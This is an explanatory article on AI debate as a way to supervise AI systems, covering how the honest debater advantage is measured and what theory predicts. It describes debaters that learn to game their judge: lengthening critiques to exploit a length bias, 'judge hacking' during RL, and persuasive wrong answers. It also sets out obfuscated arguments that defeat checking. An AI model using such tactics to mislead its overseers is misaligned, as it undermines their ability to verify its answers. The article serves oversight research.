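# Honest debater advantage: measuring whether true positions win AI debates more often than false ones

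## How AI debate works and why the honest side needs an advantage

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers over several rounds. A judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. The winning debater earns a reward. Developers can train the debaters on this reward, so that over many debates they learn to make arguments that win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

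Debate addresses a problem that gets worse as AI improves. Developers commonly shape language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when raters cannot, training teaches a model merely to sound truthful. Researchers call the search for a remedy "scalable oversight". In debate, a second, equally capable system looks for flaws that the supervisor would miss.

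Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The judge might be instructed, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know any of this beforehand. The exchange ends when one agent has no further reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

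The judge sees only the line of argument that the two agents chose to pursue, not every consideration that bears on Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of Go determine who won, whereas in a debate a judge decides and can be wrong.

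### The claim underneath the method

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Where it holds, they hope that in the game's Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

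Debate rewards honesty only if true positions win more often than false ones, because the reward depends on the verdict of a judge who, by assumption, cannot check the answer. Suppose a debater defending the true answer wins 60 debates in 100 against an equally skilled opponent. A system that picks its own answer then earns more reward by picking the true one, so training pushes it towards true answers. If the figure is 40, training pushes it equally strongly towards false answers, and at 50 the reward favors neither. Without an answer key, the developer can see only that the system is getting better at winning, not whether it is becoming more honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) formally requires that, in any debate protocol, no dishonest answer earns a higher reward than an honest one when both debaters play their best responses.

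The claim could be false in several ways. Exposing a lie can be much harder than telling it. Buhl and colleagues discuss "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. An opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show where the argument fails. Irving and colleagues themselves worry that the judge may hold a belief that no rebuttal can change. They also concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

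The judge may also have a bias, such as a preference for longer arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Early runs had no word limit on critiques. Because the judge favoured length, the critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem, including those with correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, and training then went much better. However, the researchers think that debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict the debaters.

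### What "honest" means in an experiment

In these studies, the honest debater is the one arguing for the correct answer, whatever the model believes or intends. An experimenter usually takes a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and tells each debater which to defend (its assigned side). Both debaters may be copies of the same model with nearly identical instructions. The honest debater advantage is how much more often a debater wins when defending the correct answer than when defending an incorrect one.

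In the original proposal, agents choose their own answers, may choose the same one, and are never forced to lie. Irving and colleagues assigned the honest and dishonest sides in their experiments, partly because people who can choose may tend to tell the truth, and testing whether lies lose requires someone to lie. If the honest side beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to optimal play would become honest. Some later work doesn't fix which side is honest. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway and its opponent defends the other. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the critic had to attack whatever solution it was given, so which player was arguing for the truth depended on whether the solution was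 right.

An experimenter can count honest wins only on questions whose correct answers are known, but debate is meant for questions without known answers. The 2026 experiment approximates the intended use by training without the known answers and using them only to measure the results. Every figure for the advantage still comes from questions that someone could already answer, so applying it to harder questions is an inference.

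### Self-play, cross-play and consultancy

In self-play, copies of one model debate each other. The two sides then have equal skill, which removes one obvious reason for the honest side to win. The term also covers training in which a system improves by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did. In cross-play, different models debate each other. This shows which model is more persuasive, but counting wins takes more care, since a strong debater may beat a weak one from either side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used cross-play to rank debaters and self-play to measure how often the judge reached the right answer.

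Debate results also need a baseline. One is the judge-alone baseline, the share of questions that the judge gets right with no debate. Another is consultancy, devised by Michael and colleagues, in which a single AI or human expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and nobody argues back. The consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, where one persuasive system faces a rater who cannot tell whether to believe it. They also doubled the consultant's length limits so that a judge would read as much per round as in a debate.

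Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is bound to mislead people. Beating the judge-alone baseline is better evidence that the debate itself helped.

### Two ways to make the judge weaker

Debate is meant for judges who know less or reason less well than the debaters. In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning. The debaters see a source of information that the judge does not, and they may reveal only small pieces of it.

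Most experiments of this type use a reading test called *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Writers who had read the whole text wrote the questions. Other readers then answered them with no time limit, and their majority vote determined the correct answer. A separate group had 45 seconds with each text, enough to skim or search for a keyword. The questions that most of this group got wrong form a "hard" subset, about half of the total. New readers with unlimited time agreed with the official answer on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

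Debate researchers cut each QuALITY question down to two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had rated the most tempting. They favour the collection's science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, because a judge cannot guess the plot from general knowledge. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges started 91% of debates between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. Debaters may quote the story. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, a program checked each quotation against the text and marked the exact matches, and judges were told to trust only those. Without that check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not find out. Later papers that use QuALITY include *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025).

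Hiding a text from the judge makes for a clean but narrow experiment, because the judge may be as capable as the debaters and lack only the text. The long-term concern is a judge who can see everything and still not follow the argument. Other studies therefore hide nothing and use a less able judge, either a smaller model or a person without expertise. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 with mathematics, logic and science questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments before judges who were either non-expert people or weaker models.

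Judges of this sort don't start at 50% accuracy. Only 41.3% of the people Carro and colleagues tested picked the true statement before reading the debate, and 57.6% did afterwards. GPT-5.2, in the role of a weaker judge, was right 84.9% of the time before reading any arguments. A judge can be weaker than the debaters on general benchmarks and still know the answer to the question being debated. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on code and logic problems and found that debate beat consultancy in three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate added nothing.

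### One debate, then a hundred

In an invented example of a hidden-text debate, two copies of a model argue about a short story that they can read and the judge cannot. In the story, Ilse keeps the landing beacon on a remote moon, and on the last night the beacon goes dark. The debate is about why. The experimenter assigns one copy answer A, the correct one, that Ilse switched it off to keep a company ship from landing. The other copy gets answer B, that the generator failed.

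In the first round, the debaters write their openings at the same time, without seeing each other's. The honest debater quotes Ilse: "Let them circle until they give up." The dishonest debater quotes the narrator: "The generator coughed twice and the stairwell went black." Both quotations are real and marked as such, and a reasonable judge can't yet tell whom to believe. In the second round, the honest debater argues that the generator failed on an earlier night and quotes a line from the following page: "By breakfast she had it running again." The dishonest debater replies that the generator could have failed again, and that Ilse was only making the best of a breakdown. In the third round, the honest debater points out that its opponent has quoted nothing about a failure on the last night. The dishonest debater repeats the stairwell line. The judge picks A. The experimenter checks the answer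 key and finds that the honest debater has won.

The honest debater's case depended mostly on the breakfast line. Without it, the judge would have had two real quotations pointing opposite ways. Refuting a lie may be easier than telling one, but the honest debater still has to find the refutation, and in practice it often misses evidence like this. When Khan and colleagues read through the debates that their human judges got wrong, they blamed the honest debater's poor choice of evidence in about two thirds of them.

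One verdict is little evidence, so suppose an experimenter runs 100 such debates, each on a different question and always between copies of the same model. If the honest debater wins 70, the model wins 70% of the time when it argues for the correct answer and 30% when it argues for the incorrect one, so the honest debater advantage is 40 percentage points. Researchers also express this gap with Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess. With two answers and fixed sides, the judge is right exactly when the honest debater wins, so the judge is also right 70 times. If the honest debater had won only 55 debates, the evidence of an advantage would be weak, because a fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses nearly one time in five.

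Whether 70 honest wins in 100 debates is a good result depends on how often the judge would have been right without them. A judge who would have been right 50 times gains 20 correct answers from the debates, but one who would have been right 80 times loses 10, even though the honest side won more than twice as often as its opponent. Carro and colleagues saw a similar drop with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. It picked the true statement 85.3% of the time before the debates and 78.9% after them. The drop falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), so it may be noise. But on those figures the judge would have done at least as well without the debates, although the honest debater won almost four in five of them.

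## How the advantage is calculated: win rates, Elo ratings and score differences

In self-play, counting the judge's verdicts is enough to measure the honest debater advantage. For cross-play, Khan and colleagues (2024) developed measures that separate a debater's skill from the advantage it gets by arguing for the true answer. Several later studies adapted these measures.

### Win rates, with sides and order swapped

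In a match, two debaters, X and Y, argue before one judge over a fixed set of questions with two possible answers each. X's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks X's answer. This rate overstates how persuasive X is if X happened to get the answers that are easier to defend, so the experimenter runs the match again with the sides swapped and averages X's two win rates. Khan and colleagues call X more persuasive than Y if this flip-averaged win rate is above 50%.

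Suppose X defends the correct answers in the first match and wins 80 of 100 debates. In the second match, Y defends the correct answers and wins 70, so X wins 30. X's flip-averaged win rate is 55%, which makes X slightly more persuasive than Y. But the honest side won 150 of the 200 debates, or 75%, so defending the correct answer mattered far more than which debater was arguing. Only the 75% figure requires an answer key, so a developer can measure persuasiveness, and select debaters for it, on questions with no known answer.

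The order of the arguments matters too, because language models acting as judges often favour the first answer or the second. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% if the correct answer always came first, and 50% if the experimenter balanced the order. Khan and colleagues showed the judge each transcript twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time. They could do this because their debaters write simultaneously, so neither argument in a round replies to the other. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues also found that judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in other formats. But judging both orders did not significantly change the judges' average accuracy, and the researchers concluded that assigning positions at random is enough and needs half as many judgements.

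When debaters take turns, swapping the order of their speeches would make the transcript incoherent, since the second speaker is answering the first. The second speaker also gets an extra chance to attack, and the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found a significant bias towards the second speaker in debates on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. They could only alternate which model opened. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and turn-by-turn debates. The two findings are compatible because, if the honest debater speaks second in half of the debates, a bias towards second speakers helps it about as often as it hurts it.

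### From win rates to ratings

A win rate describes one pair of debaters. To compare many, researchers use Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. The probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

where E1 and E2 are their ratings. Only the difference matters. Equal ratings mean 50%, and each lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a debater who is 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time. The 400 is a convention. With 500 in its place, a lead of 200 points would mean 72% instead of 76%, so rating gaps from two studies are comparable only if both use the same scale. The zero point is arbitrary as well, and Khan and colleagues set it at the rating of an unmodified Claude 2.1.

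Debate researchers collect all the results before finding the ratings that fit them best, whereas a chess federation updates a player's rating after each game. Researchers can fit one rating per debater to flip-averaged win rates. This is the debater's aggregate rating, which measures its persuasiveness regardless of side.

Elo ratings usually can't match every observed win rate exactly. Suppose X beats Y in 64% of debates, Y beats Z in 64%, and X beats Z in 70%. A win rate of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points, so the first two results put X 200 points above Z. That lead predicts that X beats Z 76% of the time, not 70%. Khan and colleagues choose the ratings with the smallest total squared error between predicted and actual win rates. In this example, X leads Y by about 85 points and Y leads Z by about 85, which predicts win rates of 62%, 62% and 73%. Kenton and colleagues instead choose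 the ratings that make the observed results most likely, because they found that this works better with small numbers of games. The choice of rating system seems to matter little. When Khan and colleagues recalculated their ratings with TrueSkill, a Bayesian alternative to Elo, the two sets correlated at 0.99 and the rankings did not change.

Both groups estimated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample at random from the recorded results, allowing repeats, and fitting the ratings again. One study did this 1,000 times and the other 500. The spread of the refitted ratings shows how far a rating might move by chance, but not how far it would move with another judge or another kind of question.

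Khan and colleagues had 20 debaters, made from four language models under different settings, such as best-of-N, in which the model writes N arguments and a second model picks the most persuasive. Playing all 190 possible pairs would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers ran a Swiss-style tournament. In each round, every debater meets the closest-ranked opponent it has not yet faced, the winner gets a point, and the organisers re-rank everyone before the next round. Four rounds came to 40 matches, each on 291 questions and each played twice with the sides exchanged.

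Matches between closely rated debaters also give more information about the gap between them. A lead of 600 points predicts a 97% win rate and a lead of 800 predicts 99%, so a lopsided result is weak evidence of the size of the gap. The drawback of close matches is that the distance between the best and worst debaters has to be estimated indirectly, through a chain of matches with the debaters in between. Carro and colleagues had only four models in their 2025 study, so they could have every model debate every other.

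### Separate ratings for the honest and dishonest sides

The aggregate rating ignores which answer is correct. To find the honest debater advantage, researchers treat each debater as two players, one that defends correct answers and one that defends incorrect answers, and fit a rating to each. Kenton and colleagues, for example, fitted ten ratings to five debaters. The probability that an honest X beats a dishonest Y is then

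win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^((Y's incorrect rating − X's correct rating)/400))

and X's advantage, in rating points, is its correct rating minus its incorrect rating.

The tournament measures this advantage only indirectly. One debater in each match is honest and the other is not, so an honest X never meets an honest Y. Khan and colleagues also excluded self-play, so an honest X never meets a dishonest X. With just two debaters, the results would fix only the sum of their advantages, not each one, because adding 50 points to both X's correct rating and Y's incorrect rating changes none of the predictions. Adding a third debater who plays both of the others makes it possible to calculate each advantage separately.

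Researchers can split the ratings by sincerity instead of correctness. The subjective questions in the 2025 study had no agreed answers, so Carro and colleagues gave each model two ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its own prior view and one for debates in which it argued against it. The difference between the two ratings measures the advantage of arguing sincerely, which is separate from the advantage of being right.

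### What a rating gap means for the judge

In self-play the ratings that matter are one model's own correct and incorrect ratings, and the honest win rate is also the judge's accuracy:

judge accuracy = honest win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage/400))

| Advantage in rating points | Judge accuracy in self-play | Honest minus dishonest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points |
| 50 | 57% | 14 points |
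| 100 | 64% | 28 points |
| 200 | 76% | 52 points |
| 300 | 85% | 70 points |
| 400 | 91% | 82 points |

A model whose honest copy wins 70 of 100 debates against its dishonest copy has an advantage of about 147 Elo points. The first 100 points raise the honest copy's win rate from 50% to 64%, but going from 300 to 400 points adds only 6 percentage points.

The formula holds exactly only if the ratings describe the debates in question. Khan and colleagues calculated ratings from matches between different models, then measured judge accuracy in self-play on 400 other questions. The link they found between ratings and accuracy is therefore an empirical result about the debaters, which the formula did not guarantee.

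### When a weaker honest debater still wins

Suppose a tournament gives X a correct rating of 120 and an incorrect rating of 20, and gives Y ratings of 300 and 100. Y is the stronger debater on either side. When X is honest, the ratings are 120 for X and 100 for Y, and X wins about 53% of the time. When Y is honest, they are 300 for Y and 20 for X, and Y wins about 83% of the time. The honest side wins 68% of the debates overall, and Y has a flip-averaged win rate of 65%. In self-play, judges would be right 64% of the time with two copies of X and 76% with two copies of Y.

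An honest X wins exactly half of its debates when the exponent in the formula is zero, which happens when X's correct rating equals Y's incorrect rating. It helps to rewrite this in terms of skill. Let S be the midpoint of a debater's two ratings and A its advantage, so that its correct rating is S + A/2 and its incorrect rating is S − A/2. The break-even condition becomes

S(Y) − S(X) = (A(X) + A(Y)) / 2

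A weaker honest debater wins at least half the time if its opponent's lead in skill is no larger than the average of their two advantages. In the example, Y leads by 130 points (200 against 70) and the average advantage is 150, so X has a 20-point margin and a 53% win rate.

Now suppose Y improves by 200 points on both sides, to 500 when honest and 300 when dishonest. Its advantage is still 200, and a judge of its self-play debates would still be right 76% of the time. But an honest X now wins only about 26% of its debates against a dishonest Y. Over all debates between X and Y, the honest side still wins 60%, because an honest Y hardly ever loses. So an honest win rate above 50% across a tournament of unequal debaters doesn't mean that a weak honest debater will usually beat a strong dishonest one. Self-play avoids this problem by matching the debaters' skill, as long as the model is equally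 able and willing to argue for either side.

### Where the ratings can mislead

A rating treats debating skill as one quantity, so if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, X must usually beat Z. Three debaters who beat each other in a circle would all get the same rating, which would wrongly predict even matches. Such circles are a known concern in self-play training, where a system may cycle through strategies without improving. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues checked for this by pairing the proposer from one point in training with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later points. They saw both roles improve early on, then level off, with no clear cycles. Win rates between current versions wouldn't have shown the improvement, since they can stay flat while both sides get better.

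A single win rate also averages over questions of very different difficulty. Suppose the honest side has no advantage on half of the questions and an advantage of 400 points on the rest. The judge then picks the honest side on 50% of the first group and 91% of the second. The combined win rate of 70% corresponds to an advantage of 151 points, which is below the true average of 200 and doesn't match either group. Training on these verdicts would reward honesty strongly on half of the questions and not at all on the rest.

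A debater's Elo rating applies only to the judges it was calculated from. When Khan and colleagues had weaker models judge the same debates, the debaters' ratings were closer together, because those judges were worse at telling good arguments from bad. Averaged over the model judges, a GPT-4-Turbo debater had a rating of 141, a Claude 2.1 debater 79 and a GPT-3.5 debater −60. Human judges, however, did about equally well with the Claude and GPT-3.5 debaters, despite the 139-point gap, and better with GPT-4-Turbo, which was only 62 points above Claude. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would predict, perhaps because models prefer text from their own family. Some later work also rates the judges.

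Finally, an advantage can be large because the debater is bad at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found that models tuned to be honest sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer, and that small changes could trigger this. Rewording part of one prompt for consultants led to concessions on a further 3% of questions. A model that always conceded when assigned the wrong answer would bring the judge to 100% accuracy and have an infinite advantage in rating points, but it would not help on questions where the model itself doesn't know which answer is wrong. They therefore advise improving debaters by aggregate rating instead of judge accuracy, because a debater that concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer loses that half of its debates, which lowers its aggregate rating.

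### The agent score difference

Elo ratings need opponents, and a consultant has none. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure for any method in which an AI argues for an answer and a judge then gives a probability to each answer. The experimenter runs the method twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to the true answer. In the other run the AI argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge then gives to the false one. With natural logarithms,

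agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

In their example, the judge gives the true answer 0.8 after hearing an AI argue for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing an AI argue for it. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Arguing for the false answer works fairly well, but arguing for the true one scores higher, so training on this score would favour the truth.

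The probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4 because they come from separate conversations. The judge gives the false answer a probability of 0.2 after hearing the truthful consultant and 0.6 after hearing the lying one. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two conversations are the same because one copy argues for each answer either way. The judge reads one transcript, so p(false) equals 1 − p(true), and the agent score difference and the judge's probability for the correct answer can each be calculated from the other. An advantage of 200 rating points then corresponds to a score difference of 1.15.

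Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure outside this case. They illustrate this with an absurd method they call OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge would be right over 90% of the time with no oversight. The agent score difference is log 1 − log 1, or zero, because the judge would believe the AI whichever answer it chose. They also used this measure to compare consultancy with a judge who hears nobody, and consultancy did worse in their small experiment of 100 questions.

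The logarithm affects the ranking of methods. Suppose a more sceptical judge than the one in the example believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.2 and a lying one with probability 0.1. Telling the truth now doubles the probability that the judge believes the consultant, so the agent score difference rises to 0.69. But if the consultant argues each side half the time, the first judge gives the true answer an average probability of 0.6, and the sceptic gives it only 0.55. The agent score difference depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, while accuracy depends on their difference. Which figure is relevant depends on how the developer would turn the judge's belief into a reward. In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on Brier scores, which measure squared error, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability. Their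 formula simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, or 0.4 in the original example.

To see whether the incentive for truth grows with ability, they also need a measure of ability that works without opponents. Their expected agent score is the average score that an AI would earn, given how often it argues for each answer:

expected agent score = q(true) × log p(true) + q(false) × log p(false)

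q(true) and q(false) are the probabilities that the AI argues for the true or the false answer. With random assignment both are one half, and the score in the example is −0.37. The probabilities can also favour whichever side is rewarded more. In one such setting, an AI with rewards of 0.8 for the true side and 0.6 for the false side would argue for the truth 57% of the time, for a score of −0.35. An AI that always took the side with the higher reward would score −0.22.

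The expected agent score has a weakness as a substitute for Elo ratings in debate. When identical debaters speak simultaneously, both it and the agent score difference depend on the same number, the judge's probability for the true answer. If that probability is above one half and the AI leans towards the higher-scoring side, both scores necessarily rise with it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the two scores did rise together in debate, but this is weaker evidence about growing skill than a rating earned against other models would be.

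### When the debaters choose their own sides

All of these measures require the experimenter to decide which debater defends the correct answer. When a proposer instead writes its own answer and a critic attacks it, the honest debater is whichever one turns out to be right, so the experimenter calculates the advantage afterwards by comparing the judge's verdicts on correct and incorrect proposals.

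Suppose a proposer solves 80 of 100 problems correctly. The judge accepts 72 of the 80 correct answers and 12 of the 20 incorrect ones. The proposer wins 90% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, an advantage of 30 percentage points. The honest side wins 80 debates, 72 as the proposer and 8 as the critic. But a judge who accepted every answer would also give the honest side 80 wins, even though the proposer would have no advantage from being right. This can't happen when sides are assigned, because each debater defends the correct answer exactly half the time.

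*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, a 2026 progress report by Wells, Velja and colleagues, measures the share of verdicts that are right, which it labels "Judge Alignment", and the share of correct proposals that the judge rejects. As training went on, the judge was right less often, mainly because it rejected a growing share of correct proposals. The critic had the last word in these debates, which the researchers see as one cause.

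Other papers use a single figure that a judge cannot inflate by accepting or rejecting nearly everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports macro-F1. An F1 score for correct proposals combines the share of them that the judge accepted with the share of accepted proposals that were correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for incorrect proposals. It is 0.66 in the example and 0.44 for the judge who accepts everything. In the three model pairings where debate helped, most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. The judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with consultancy, and rejected correct answers about as often. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training because it rewards bad reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

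In 2026 Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 for a judge who is always wrong to 1 for one who is always right. Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of incorrect answers that it accepts and rejects. Then

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

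The formula gives 0.33 for the example. For a judge who accepts everything, it gives zero divided by zero, which statisticians conventionally count as 0. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in this figure during training as the sign that the model is learning to exploit the judge.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic may agree with the proposer, in which case both are honest or both are dishonest and the verdict is not a win for one over the other. Differences in question difficulty also complicate the measurement. When sides are assigned, an experimenter can see a model argue for both the right and the wrong answer to the same question, but when models choose, their wrong answers cluster on hard questions. In the open debates of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer to 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and Kenton and colleagues suspected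 that the rest were harder than average. A judge may therefore accept a wrong answer because the question is hard, so comparing right and wrong proposals would understate the honest side's advantage on questions of equal difficulty.

Sampling many answers to each question gets around this. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) drew 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each problem, along with 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model score them. It then measured how often the highest-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions was correct, for n from 1 to 20. Accuracy rises with n if correct solutions tend to score higher than incorrect ones to the same problem, and falls if they tend to score lower. On ten coding problems without a critic, larger n raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the extra wins came from persuasive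 wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy rose with n.

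## What theory predicts about who wins

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a fast but limited computer program and assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make mistakes. They work out which questions such a debate settles correctly. Later papers study how much of the honest side's advantage remains when the debaters have limits and the judge makes errors.

### Perfect debaters and a reliable judge

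A false answer to a complicated question usually depends on several smaller claims, at least one of which must also be false. The dishonest debater has to defend all of them, so the honest debater can win by refuting one, provided the judge treats a single exposed falsehood as decisive. Irving and colleagues suspect that people may find this rule unnatural, since a judge who sees one of a debater's claims refuted may still believe another that is more emotionally persuasive.

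Their example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the debaters are asked how many primes are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the dishonest debater claims seven. The judge can add and test whether a single number is prime, but cannot do the whole count. The rules make the dishonest debater split its claim in two, so it claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The honest debater says the second half is false. The dishonest debater splits that half into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the honest debater picks the upper half again. After two more splits, the dishonest debater is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge tests 15, and the honest debater wins. If the debater making the claim had honestly said six, its opponent would have had no false half to pick.

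Four splits narrow a range of 16 numbers to one. Each further split doubles the range that can be handled, so 100 splits would be enough for a range of 2^100 numbers, and the judge would still test only one of them.

Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity classes, which group problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, the problems that a program can solve in a time that grows polynomially with their size. A judge who checks the work of a single AI can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters and polynomially many turns, the judge can reach PSPACE, the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. For a yes-or-no question q, the true answer is yes exactly when

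∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, the debater arguing for "yes" has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever its opponent replies (x₁), it can make a further statement (x₂), and so on until the judge H accepts. Because the game is zero-sum, the opponent will use any reply that keeps the judge from accepting. A debater can therefore be sure of winning only if its answer is true.

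### What experiments measure instead

In the theorem, the honest debater wins every debate. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and it predicts no particular win rate for real debaters. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the honest debater could have used the evidence better in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Real judges are also imperfect. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. A 70% win rate for the honest side is therefore compatible with the theorem. Better debaters could raise or lower that rate, because the dishonest side can improve too.

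Irving and colleagues came closer to optimal play in a game about images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, could not see the image. Two players who could see it took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, until the judge had seen six. The players were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. Without that commitment, the honest player won on only 74.4%.

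Even with near-optimal play, the honest side lost on about one image in nine. Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example calling a 5 an 8. This is probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not refute a false 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

### Obfuscated arguments

The honest debater in the prime-counting game always knows which half contains the lie, because it has enough computing power to count the primes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people, who lacked that power, largely on physics questions. They changed the rules whenever they found a tactic that helped the dishonest side. One such tactic was overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% looks better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. Barnes and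 Christiano therefore scored debaters' probabilities instead of counting wins. With a logarithmic score, for example, the honest estimate averages −0.10, which is better than the exaggerated estimate's −0.18.

They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. To build one, a dishonest debater supports its answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then supports that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it has usually assumed enough falsehoods to prove almost anything, without needing to know which claims are false.

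Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A dishonest debater arguing that this number has no prime factors picks some number X and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X, and that none is larger. The honest debater can show with a quick test that RSA-2048 is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false, but it would need to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the proof behind the quick test must be wrong, but that it cannot tell which. Barnes and Christiano consider this example too simple to cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that factoring is the harder task. But for every physics question they were studying, they managed to build obfuscated arguments that they could not distinguish from honest ones.

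The honest side's advantage can nearly disappear when neither debater can find the flaw in a long false argument. Suppose a debater supports its answer with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and the debate has time to examine ten. If the answer is false, one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Examining ten steps at random exposes the error 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees ten correct steps, just as it would if the answer were true. A judge who accepts every argument that survives will accept all of the true ones and 99% of the false ones, while a judge who distrusts such arguments will reject nearly all of both. Either way, the debater gains at most one percentage point from being right. If the honest side presents the argument in half of the debates and attacks it in the other half, it wins 50.5% overall. Raising that to 70% would require examining 400 of the 1,000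 steps, which would leave little reason to hold a debate instead of checking the whole argument.

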